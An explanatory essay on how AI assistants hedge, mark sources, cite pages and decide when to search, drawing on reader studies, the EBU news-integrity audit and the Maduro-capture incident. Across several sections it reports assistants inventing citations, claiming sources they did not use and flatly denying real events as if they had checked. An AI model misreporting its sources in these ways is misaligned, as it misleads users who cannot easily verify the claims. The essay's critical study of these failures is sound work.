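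Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined hedges that match a model's confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In two experiments, 301 people read answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC values of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who saw only the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance. These participants also tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers to multiple-choice questions.

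In the second experiment, the researchers varied the stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. Participants responded to the stated confidence as intended. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them identify the right answers. An invented official or section number makes a policy summary longer and more specific, so it might increase trust in the whole summary.

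The researchers then kept only the ratings from cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But this only simulated an assistant whose hedges consistently track its confidence. No participant used one, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on such hedges over time.

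Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it. Someone reading about a new regulation is in a better position because an official text usually exists. A hedge gives that reader a reason to be careful, and a source marker can also identify the document to check.

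More recent work has tried to make hedges sound less mechanical. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, who work on faithful calibration, argue that adding a hedge to every sentence isn't enough. Their trained model scores each sentence, then a second model rewrites the whole answer using style instructions and a choice of hedges suited to each score. In human evaluations, the rewritten text beat the strongest competing method an average of 96% of the time on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Those evaluations measured how people liked the wording, not whether it helped them spot false claims.

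### One paragraph, three ways

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models offer a way to compare these approaches. Suppose again that an assistant has only Anthropic's post about the return of Fable 5. It writes an unmarked paragraph and adds a blanket disclaimer:

> On June 12, the government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the directive because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler signed it. The government lifted the controls on June 30. This summary may contain errors, so important details are worth checking against official sources.

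The disclaimer is accurate, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive. But it applies equally to the dates, which Anthropic published, and to the signatory, whose name the assistant guessed, so a reader who took it seriously would have to check everything.

A second version has a hedge in every sentence:

> It appears that on June 12, the government applied export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspended the models for all users. The Bureau of Industry and Security likely issued the directive because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler probably signed it. The government seems to have lifted the controls on June 30.

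This version makes well-documented dates sound doubtful, and "probably" still overstates the case for Kessler. It's also unclear whether "likely" applies to the bureau's role or the motive. Better confidence scores would improve the choice of hedges, but readers still wouldn't know which claims came from Anthropic.

The third version uses a source marker only where the basis changes:

> According to Anthropic's post, the government applied export controls to both models on June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended the models for all users, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. I infer that the finding prompted the controls. From memory, the Bureau of Industry and Security handles such controls, so it probably issued the directive imposing them. The post doesn't name the official who signed it.

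The first marker covers two sentences, and the reader can check both against a single page. The motive is now clearly the assistant's inference. "Probably" appears once, on a claim that is uncertain given the assistant's evidence. The assistant left out the false name instead of marking it as a guess. It could have written "I'm guessing that Jeffrey Kessler signed it", but few readers would have any use for the guess.

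The markers are only as reliable as the assistant's record of its sources. Software can check "according to Anthropic's post" against the page, especially if it links each label to a stored passage. It can't check "from memory" this way, and a model could attach that phrase to a guess.

### Does marking clutter the text?

One objection is that these markers make a summary tedious and readers will soon ignore them. Kent's colleagues raised an early version of it. One accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision", and others pointed out that many readers want only the general idea and will miss fine distinctions however carefully a writer makes them. Kent admitted they had a point. The unopened tables in the probability experiments also support the objection, as does the length of the third version above, which has 78 words, compared with 52 for the paragraph without its disclaimer.

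Part of the answer is to use fewer markers. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow IPCC authors to state a finding as fact, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. An assistant can do the same for claims that its source clearly supports. It can also group claims by their basis. The export controls summary, given at the start as a table of eleven claims, switches between attested, recalled, inferred and guessed claims so often that it would need eight markers. It would need only three if the assistant put the attested claims first, then the recalled one and then the inferences, and left out the guesses. But strict grouping can break up the order of events and put an inference about a motive well after the event it explains.

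Where the markers appear also matters. Wintle and colleagues found that people largely ignored guidance they had to open or hover over, but their interpretations improved considerably when the guidance was in the sentence. This suggests that "I infer" in the text would work better than a colored icon or a general warning at the bottom of the page. The evidence is indirect because the experiment tested probability ranges, and none of the reader studies described here tested source markers.

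With fewer markers, readers also have to know what an unmarked sentence means. In the third version, they have to assume that "Anthropic suspended the models" still comes from the post named in the sentence before. Tariana speakers don't have this problem, because their grammar requires an evidential. An English-language assistant could state its rule once, at the top: "Unless marked otherwise, this summary follows Anthropic's post." This is specific enough for readers to check, unlike a general disclaimer. Researchers could test it by planting one false detail in a policy summary and comparing how often and how quickly readers find it with each of the three kinds of wording.

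## Citations and whether they support the claim

A source marker such as "according to the notice" shows where a claim supposedly came from, and a citation adds a link or passage that readers can check. Checking matters because an assistant can attach a real, official link to a claim that the page doesn't contain. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so most readers won't notice the error.

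### How a citation gets attached

An assistant can cite sources as it writes. Its software splits the retrieved pages into numbered passages, places them in the model's context and prompts the model to give a passage number after each sentence. The model predicts that number as it predicts any other token, so it may pick a passage that covers the same topic without supporting the sentence.

Alternatively, the model can write its answer first, and software can then search for a passage that matches each claim. This guarantees that the cited page exists, since the search found it. But the model may have recalled or guessed the claim, and a search for matching text tends to find pages that agree with it. Suppose a model recalls that the imaginary rule requiring data centers to report their electricity use takes effect on January 5, 2026. A search for that date will find the official October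 2025 notice that gives it but could easily miss the December notice that moved the start to July, leaving the outdated claim with an official citation.

A passage can also support a claim without having influenced it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) treats support and reliance as separate properties. It cites Wallat and colleagues (2025), who found that for up to 57% of citations in the settings they studied, the model had not relied on the source but had used it to justify its answer after the fact. Support is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true. Reliance matters when the source changes, because a model that answers from memory will give the old answer even if the new page contradicts it.

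Researchers can test whether an answer relies on a source by altering the source and seeing whether the answer changes to match. When Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in a source, all five answers used the new value, but five is a small sample and they didn't complete the planned test. Measuring how much attention a model pays to a passage is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Concept-Grounded Attention*, Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) added a component to a model to steer it toward relevant concepts. The model gave those concepts 2.76 times as much attention as irrelevant ones, but the ratio was the same when the researchers switched the component off.

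### Counting citation support

Two projects shaped how researchers measure whether a citation supports a claim. In 2021 Google researchers proposed a standard called AIS, for "Attributable to Identified Sources". A claim meets the standard if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [claim]." In 2023 Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark that turned this idea into two scores. Software can calculate both using a model that judges whether one text entails another.

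Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to such support. A citation counts against precision if either the statement lacks full support, or the cited passage can't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without that passage.

The table scores an imaginary summary of the data center rule, written in September 2026:

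| Statement | Cited documents | Full support | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency adopted the rule in September 2025 | Final notice | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It moved the start from January 5 to July 6, 2026 | Final notice, for the old date; delay notice, for the new one | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Reports must cover electricity use | Final notice; a press release about water | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| In August 2026 it exempted small sites because of industry complaints | Amendment, which doesn't mention complaints | No | 0 of 1 |
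| About 400 sites must report | None | No | None to count |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. If the assistant deleted the last statement and the citation to the press release, recall would rise to 75% and precision to 80%.

The fourth statement shows why it helps to divide a text into atomic claims. The exemption is well documented, but the statement as a whole fails because the motive lacks support. An assistant can also raise recall while lowering precision by listing ten pages after every sentence. Each sentence is then more likely to have support somewhere, but the reader has more pages to search for it.

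Neither score measures whether a claim is true. The sentence "The rule takes effect on January 5, 2026", cited to the final notice, scores 100% on both.

### Ways a citation fails

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check thousands of AI answers to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the sourcing problems they found into 14 types, and many of its examples concern governments and laws.

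Sometimes the cited source doesn't exist. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a made-up Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name. Copilot and Gemini also produced convincing links to nonexistent pages, some of them apparently on broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed an article.

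More often the page is real but doesn't contain the claim. ChatGPT cited a BBC article for the statement that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up bird flu zones in which farmers had to keep poultry indoors, but the article contained no such statement. All of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. The false claim included specific counties and a plausible measure, as filler usually does, and the link made it look sourced.

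Citations that only partly support a claim are harder to catch, because a quick look at the page seems to confirm it. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited mentioned fentanyl, but described the tariffs as a punishment for the countries' failure to stop trafficking. Perplexity wrote that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. One of its sources mentioned 25 years in power, but he spent four of those years as prime minister.

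An outdated source can fully support a claim that is no longer true. Copilot reported that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, which matched the 2023 article it cited from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. But Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake when it named Francis as the current pope and cited a page reporting that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. It had apparently relied on its training data instead of the page.

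Perplexity once found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and wrote that, "according to" the broadcaster, he hadn't given one. An assistant can make the same mistake in a policy summary if it reports that a rule has no exemptions because a press release doesn't mention any.

Some citations support no claim in the answer. Finnish journalists called these "ceremonial citations". Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

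### What 22 broadcasters found

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the study in full. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", between May 24 and June 10, 2025. Some broadcasters added their own questions. In all, 271 journalists reviewed just over 3,000 answers in 14 languages, without knowing which assistant had written them.

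The journalists rated each answer on accuracy (with a separate rating for quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 31% had a significant sourcing problem. The last column of the table comes from the raw counts in the report's appendix.

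| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest serious factual errors, so an assistant can be right fairly often and still leave readers unable to confirm what it says. Gemini did misquote more than the other assistants, and the EBU's headline figure for accuracy problems, 20%, includes misquotations. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

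Two problems explain most of Gemini's result. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were false or impossible to verify. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers. In one answer, Gemini said its breakdown was drawn from NPR sources, then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. The EBU suspects that the journalists' instructions were partly responsible, because each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". If so, asking a model to name its sources can lead it to name sources it didn't use.

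The 31% is the share of whole answers that the journalists rated as having a significant sourcing problem, including answers with no links. It is therefore neither citation precision nor citation recall.

Some features of the design probably made the assistants look better than they would in ordinary use. The broadcasters chose the questions well in advance, so few concerned stories that were still changing. They picked topics they had already covered, and they lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI companies off their sites. Other features worked against the assistants. Free versions are often weaker than paid ones, and the instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have raised Gemini's error rate. The journalists were also judging products that compete with their employers.

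Results varied widely by question. 46% of answers about how Trump calculated the tariffs had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 18% of answers about whether Türkiye is in the EU. The EBU found that assistants struggled with detailed information, complicated timelines and fast-moving stories, all of which are common in policy news.

These rates are for assistants from the middle of 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current ones may do much better. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round published in February 2025. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research "on a rolling basis", according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on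 an EBU event in Geneva, still relied on the figures from October 2025.

### Answers with quotations

One might require an assistant to quote its source for every claim, because software can easily check whether a quotation appears in a document. Al Ameen (2026) offers some evidence on how well this works in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, a study of 16 invented companies with public documents such as filings, job postings and articles. Four language models answered 128 questions about each company's private affairs, such as whether it was about to be sold. When a model backed its answer with a quotation, the answer was right 49% to 73% of the time, depending on the model.

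Al Ameen compared the models with a program that extracts exact passages, labels each one with a status such as asserted, denied, planned or hypothetical, and then applies fixed rules to reach an answer. The answers it certified were right 93% of the time. Al Ameen attributes the difference to the order of the steps, since the language models produced their quotations alongside their answers instead of deriving the answers from them.

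Even when an answer was right, the quotations often failed to prove it. When the documents included ordinary prose articles, the models' evidence proved 18% to 56% of the answers it was given for, compared with 70% for the program.

A formula from the same study shows how this can happen:

accuracy = L × R + G,

where L is the share of questions that the documents answer, R is the share of those that the reader gets right, and G is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck. Suppose a set of documents answers 40 of 100 questions. A model gets 30 of the 40 right and guesses correctly on 15 of the remaining 60, so its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.15 = 45%. A third of its right answers have no basis in the documents, and it could still attach a real quotation to each of them.

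The program has an advantage in this comparison because Al Ameen invented the companies and read their documents many times while building it. It also declines to answer when its evidence conflicts, which tends to raise the accuracy of the answers it does give. Questions about a company's secrets are harder than questions about a published regulation, so the models' figures would probably be higher for a policy summary.

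One of the program's rules would help with policy summaries, though. The program never uses a statement about a plan to answer a question about what has happened, so a scheduled start date could not support a claim that a policy took effect.

### Nonexistent references in official documents

An assistant that quotes an official document accurately may still pass on an invented source, because some governments have published documents that cite them. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the policy of the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which gives grants to local projects. Hennepin County, Minnesota, and other plaintiffs sued. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), issued on August 19, barred HHS from carrying out the policy until the court decides the case.

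In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the department's calls for grant applications cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Of seven cited articles, two appeared to be entirely invented and three others didn't exist as cited, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*.

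An assistant that summarized this ruling from the headlines would cite real pages for two claims that the ruling doesn't support. Techdirt's headline treats the department's use of AI as settled, but the judge's sentence stops short of saying that the department used it. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) suggests that recipients kept their money. The department had terminated nearly all of the grants, and although Cooper blocked the policy, he did not order the department to restore them because he had doubts about the court's jurisdiction, as K-12 Dive reported.

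HealthDay also describes an earlier case, in which the Washington Post examined the first version of the White House's "MAHA Report" on children's health in 2025. The Post counted 522 scientific footnotes, at least 21 of which linked to dead pages, and found that several of the cited studies did not exist. A study that appears in no journal is much stronger evidence of invention than a dead link, since publishers move and delete pages. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy over references to such studies.

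The safest approach is for an assistant to separate what a document says from what the document's sources found. "A 2019 study found that the program had no effect" is a claim about the study. "The department cites a 2019 study as showing that the program had no effect" is a claim only about the department's document, which the assistant can attest to. The assistant could then search for the study and report if nothing turned up. This extra step would not raise its ALCE scores, because the department's document supports the second sentence whether or not the study exists.

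### Tying a label to a record

Some researchers want assistants to keep a record of the evidence for each claim and to derive any label from that record. Ozturk and Aydiner's Knowledge Layer Model is an open specification for such records. It lists what an assistant should store with each answer: the claims, the passages linked to them, the version of each source, an assessment of the support and a list of what remains unknown. If the assistant can't measure something, such as a confidence score, it must store an empty value and the reason, rather than a zero or a default of 0.5.

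The next table applies this idea to the four kinds of claim in a policy summary:

| Label | What the record would hold | What software could check |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The passage, with its location, date and version | Whether the passage exists and supports the claim |
| Inferred | The claims it starts from and the reasoning | Whether those claims have support, and simple steps such as subtracting dates |
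| Recalled | No passage, and the reason for its absence | Only that no passage is linked |
| Guessed | The same as for a recalled claim | Only that no passage is linked |

With such a record, the software could block the phrase "the notice states" unless a passage from the notice supported the claim. It would still need a confidence score to separate recalled claims from guesses.

Storing the cited version matters because agencies overwrite their web pages. Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a system can cite the right passage from a document that no longer exists in that form. Without a saved copy, nobody can confirm that the citation was accurate when the assistant wrote it. They also warn that a complete, unaltered record may describe a wrong answer.

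The evidence that the approach works is thin. Ozturk and Aydiner tested a system that their own organization develops, and they are unusually open about its failures. They have not yet run the evaluation that matters most here, in which people would judge whether the linked passages support the claims. The system's automatic tests did badly at separating passages that contradict a claim from passages that don't address it. Two diagnostics had an AUC of 0.008, which means they put almost every pair in the wrong order. Chance is 0.5, and the researchers had required at least 0.65. This may be because contradictory passages share most of their words with the claim. "The rule takes effect on July 6" looks much more like "The rule takes effect on January 5" than a passage about fees does.

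An assistant that searches can retrieve and cite the right document even though the model never saw the relevant words. In 118 of 221 selected cases, one system had cut the text containing the answer before passing the material to the model. This failure is easy to overlook because a log would still list the document as retrieved. After a repair, the text reached the model in all 221 cases. Ozturk and Aydiner note that this shows only that the text was present, not that the answers improved.

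In a further experiment, the system adjusted the model's weights to deliver a piece of knowledge, instead of placing text in the model's context. None of the 15 attempts produced a successful answer. For a recent regulation, supplying the text still looks like the better option.

### Counting independent sources

A record can also show how many sources support a claim, but two pages may share one source. HealthDay lists the Washington Post as its source for the count of footnotes in the MAHA Report, so an assistant that cites both is relying on a single newspaper's count. Many reports on a new regulation similarly restate a single press release. Al Ameen's program handles this by grouping copies of an announcement and counting each group as one source.

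Duggal and colleagues tested whether language models can make this judgment themselves. They built an artificial network of claims and sources in which a claim's status depended on confirmation from independent sources, much like a newsroom's rule that two independent sources must confirm a story. Large models (72 to 122 billion parameters) that were given the confirmation rule and had to apply it themselves made assertions without enough support in 19% to 68% of cases. When software worked out each claim's status and supplied it to the models, the rate fell to between 0% and 5%. In a small model they trained for the task, it fell from 28% to 0.1%.

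So knowing a rule about sources was not enough for these models to follow it, and they did far better when another program did the counting. This supports using software to derive labels from a record, but the evidence is weaker for real news, where someone first has to establish which sources are independent. The artificial network supplied that information, and Duggal and colleagues left detecting independence automatically in real documents for later work. Detection is difficult because an article rarely states that its author worked entirely from a press release.

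In the same study, giving the models explicit dates raised their accuracy on a set of time-dependent questions by 13 to 25 percentage points, regardless of model size. A more elaborate system for tracking versions did no better than text with dates attached. An assistant could label each retrieved passage with its publication date with almost no extra work, which might have helped Copilot detect that its NATO article was two years old.

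### Judging from the text alone

Without a record or a citation, a reader has only the wording to go on. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that this can't be enough. Their proof begins with a question that has an answer in one possible world and none in another. For example, a user asks, "What did the agency's August guidance say about small sites?" An honest model should report the guidance in the world where the agency published it, and decline to answer in the world where the agency published nothing.

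A model without search receives the same question in both worlds, so it must respond with the same probabilities in both. Suppose honesty means giving the appropriate response at least 90% of the time. The model would have to report the guidance with a probability of at least 0.9, to be honest in one world, and decline with a probability of at least 0.9, to be honest in the other. This is impossible because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The same proof works for any required rate above 50%.

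Search lets the model respond differently depending on whether the guidance exists, but a reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether it did. If checking an answer takes longer than the reader is willing to take, a report of real guidance looks the same as a good imitation. Mason and Anand prove a related result for automated supervisors, which have the same problem when they reward a model's answers.

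The proof depends mainly on the assumption that an invented answer can be as plausible as a true one. In practice, an answer's wording gives weak clues about whether it is invented. Mason and Anand tested four families of open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Invented answers tended to be longer, and length alone separated them from true ones with an AUC of 0.63. Combinations of clues from the text never exceeded 0.70, while the models' probabilities for each token, which ordinary readers can't see, reached 0.757.

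The models' stated confidence performed worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36. It was highest for plausible inventions, such as a medical syndrome with a made-up name. These scores are far below what Yona and colleagues found typical of confidence signals, though this study's use of deliberate trap questions may explain much of the gap. A user can set the same trap by accident when asking about guidance that an agency never issued.

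A citation helps by making a claim faster to check. A link to a 300-page notice doesn't help much, but a quoted passage with its page number lets the reader confirm a start date in seconds. Software can also test a link before the reader sees the answer. This test is especially valuable for references. Mason and Anand found that models generated invented citations with more confidence than real ones, so a confidence score would tend to let the invented ones through, but a search for the article or docket number would usually catch them.

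## Deciding when to search, and what assistants are told about recent events

An assistant can cite a web page only if it searches for one, and it doesn't search for every question. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the capture, although both could search the web.

### Memory or search

In many assistants, the model itself decides whether to search. Its instructions describe the search tool, and it can respond with either ordinary text or a search request. It predicts the request as it predicts any other text, so the choice depends on its training, the wording of the question and its instructions about searching. A company can also put a separate program, called a router, in front of the model to decide which tools or how much computing power a question gets. Live search is slow and expensive, so companies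 don't run it for every question. They don't disclose how their routing works, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

In principle, an assistant should search when

(q − p) × L > c,

where p is the chance that an answer from memory is right, q is the chance that an answer after a search is right, L is the harm done by a wrong answer and c is the cost of searching. If a wrong start date does 20 times as much harm as a search costs, searching pays off whenever it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. The difficulty is estimating p, which a model will tend to overestimate for facts that changed after its cutoff.

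Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 messages from real users to four models. An automated judge rated the factuality of the answers on a scale up to 5. For the messages that led a model to search, the researchers also collected answers with search turned off.

| Model | Messages that led to a search | Factuality with search | Same messages, search off | Messages the model chose not to search for |
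|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but searching slightly lowered Claude's factuality score, while it raised the scores of the other three models. All four scored highest on the messages they chose to answer from memory. This suggests that they can often tell when they don't need to search, although those messages may have been easier. The judge's scores are rough, since they came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

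A model's behavior doesn't fully determine what users of a product see. Amani and colleagues also collected conversations donated by 613 users, in which Claude searched in only about 2.6% of its turns. That figure can't be compared directly with the 825 searches in the experiment because the donated conversations include older models and follow-up messages.

### Words that trigger a search

Few of those 1,000 messages may have been about recent news. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested models directly on recent news. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, to their knowledge after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 general knowledge questions. Every question had a "not enough information" option. They tested five commercial products with each company's own search tools, but only three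 had search records reliable enough to interpret.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast used search on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small used it on 20% of the news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although a search would probably have found the answer. An assistant that does this when asked about a new regulation avoids inventing its contents but tells the user nothing about it.

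All three products searched more often when the question contained a word such as "recent" or "latest", or a year:

| Product | Searched when the question had a time cue | Searched when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Many policy questions have no such cue. "Who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security?" and "Do data centers have to report their electricity use?" both sound like requests for settled facts. Adding "as of December 2026" may make a search more likely. Several models used Vietnam's new provinces when the question named a recent month, but this evidence is only suggestive because Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted the questions by cue afterward and didn't test the same question with and without one.

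Their instructions may also have contributed. Grok and Mistral received an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received it because of an error in the researchers' code, but its searches followed the same pattern.

Even strong cues don't guarantee a search. *Look It Up* (2025) used 288 questions that no model could reliably answer without current information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 93.9% of them and GPT-5-mini for 87.5%, so they answered 18 and 36 questions, respectively, without searching.

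Searching for everything would cause different errors. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines searches that can't improve an answer, including those for questions with a false premise. A model without search may decline to answer such a question, while the same model with search collects loosely related pages and attempts an answer. For example, a user might ask which hospitals are exempt from a rule that has no exemptions, and the assistant might find a different rule that exempts some. The paper's mitigations helped only partly.

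### The capture of Maduro

President Trump announced on the morning of January 3, 2026, that US forces had captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several assistants about the capture, which multiple news organizations had already reported. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and attributed the confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", according to Barrett's account, which the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity called the premise "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025".

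Claude and Google's assistant, Gemini, got the news right. They presumably searched, because no model's training data could have included a raid that had happened the same day.

Wired called the errors "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and Wired warned readers that such tools may be out of date. The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the earlier error happened because ChatGPT hadn't searched, not because of the cutoff. OpenAI says that ChatGPT chooses when to search based on the question, and Perplexity promises real-time web content. The Tow Center therefore called the failure a "product defect" and objected to making users responsible for routing decisions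 they can't see.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to the answer. If the system flagged the question because it sounded strange, this is a bad way to ration search. Questions about a president's sudden capture or an overnight ban on an AI model sound strange because older text doesn't mention these events.

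The Tow Center's repeat test is weaker evidence of erratic routing than it looks, because the right answer on January 5 might reflect a repair. When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the problem, it no longer made the error, and he suspected that OpenAI had already patched it. But OpenAI couldn't have retrained the model in a few hours, so a patch would also have been a change to the product around it. Wired's explanation is correct for a model without search, but it doesn't excuse an assistant that has search and fails to use it.

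### A denial is also a claim

"Maduro has not been captured" may sound like caution toward an unconfirmed report, but it is a factual claim and needs a basis like any other. Perplexity's reply contained at least four claims:

| Claim in the reply | Probable basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No credible report or official record supports the premise | Outdated text, or nothing | False |
| The US has not captured Maduro | Inferred from older text that doesn't mention it | False |
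| Maduro was president as of late 2025 | Recalled, or from an older page | Correct |
| Reports of a capture probably come from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios | Filler | False |

The Tow Center called this reply "technically accurate" because it gave a date for its information, but the date applies only to the third claim. The first claim is the most misleading because it reads like the result of a search. The fourth claim could lead a user to distrust the accurate news reports.

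Training data that ends in September 2024 would be the same whether or not the US captured Maduro in January 2026. The absence of the event from that data is therefore no evidence about it. A model can reasonably consider such an event unlikely in advance, but the user's question is also evidence:

odds after the question = odds before × (chance of the question if the event happened ÷ chance of the question if it didn't).

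Suppose a model puts the odds that a capture has happened at 1 to 999, and people are 1,000 times as likely to ask about a capture if it has happened than if it hasn't. Once someone asks, the odds are about even. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a question about a seemingly improbable event can justify a search but not a flat denial.

Without search, an assistant has no basis for confirming or denying a reported event from after its training data ends. Suppose a user asks a model trained on data up to January 2026 why the government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June. Replying "There were no such restrictions" would be a false inference, and if the model accepts the premise, it will probably invent a reason. A better answer is "My information ends in January 2026, so I can't tell whether that happened."

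### Predicting how long a fact stays true

In 2023 Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi proposed a way to decide which recalled facts need checking. Their model predicted how long a given fact would remain true. An assistant could then lower its confidence in facts that had probably expired, and either leave them out or look them up. It could do this without any information about a particular change, because the prediction relies on how often facts of that kind change.

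A simple version of the idea assumes that a fact is equally likely to end in any month. The chance that it is still true t months after the cutoff is then

e^(−t/d),

where d is the average lifetime of such facts in months. The lifetimes in this table are invented:

| Recalled fact | Assumed average lifetime | Chance it is still true after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| The department that an agency belongs to | 50 years | 98% |
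| The head of the agency | 3 years | 76% |
| The stage that a draft rule has reached | 3 months | 4% |

If a search always finds the right answer, then under the penalties in the earlier example, an assistant should look up who heads the agency and what stage the draft has reached, but it could name the department from memory.

However, many policy facts don't become outdated at random. A rule due to start on July 6 takes effect that day unless somebody postpones it, so an assistant should compare the date it remembers with today's. The formula is also little help with rare events. Maduro had been president since 2013. If we assume that leaders like him stay in office for 12 years on average, the formula gives a 90% chance that he was still president 15 months after ChatGPT's cutoff. An assistant that searched only when its information was probably outdated would have relied on memory. The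 user's mention of a capture was a much stronger reason to search than the typical length of a presidency.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Companies also give their models written rules about events after the cutoff. According to Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Anthropic was the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products as of April 2026. The prompt dated September 1 in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of June 2026. It tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify without search. For questions such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search.

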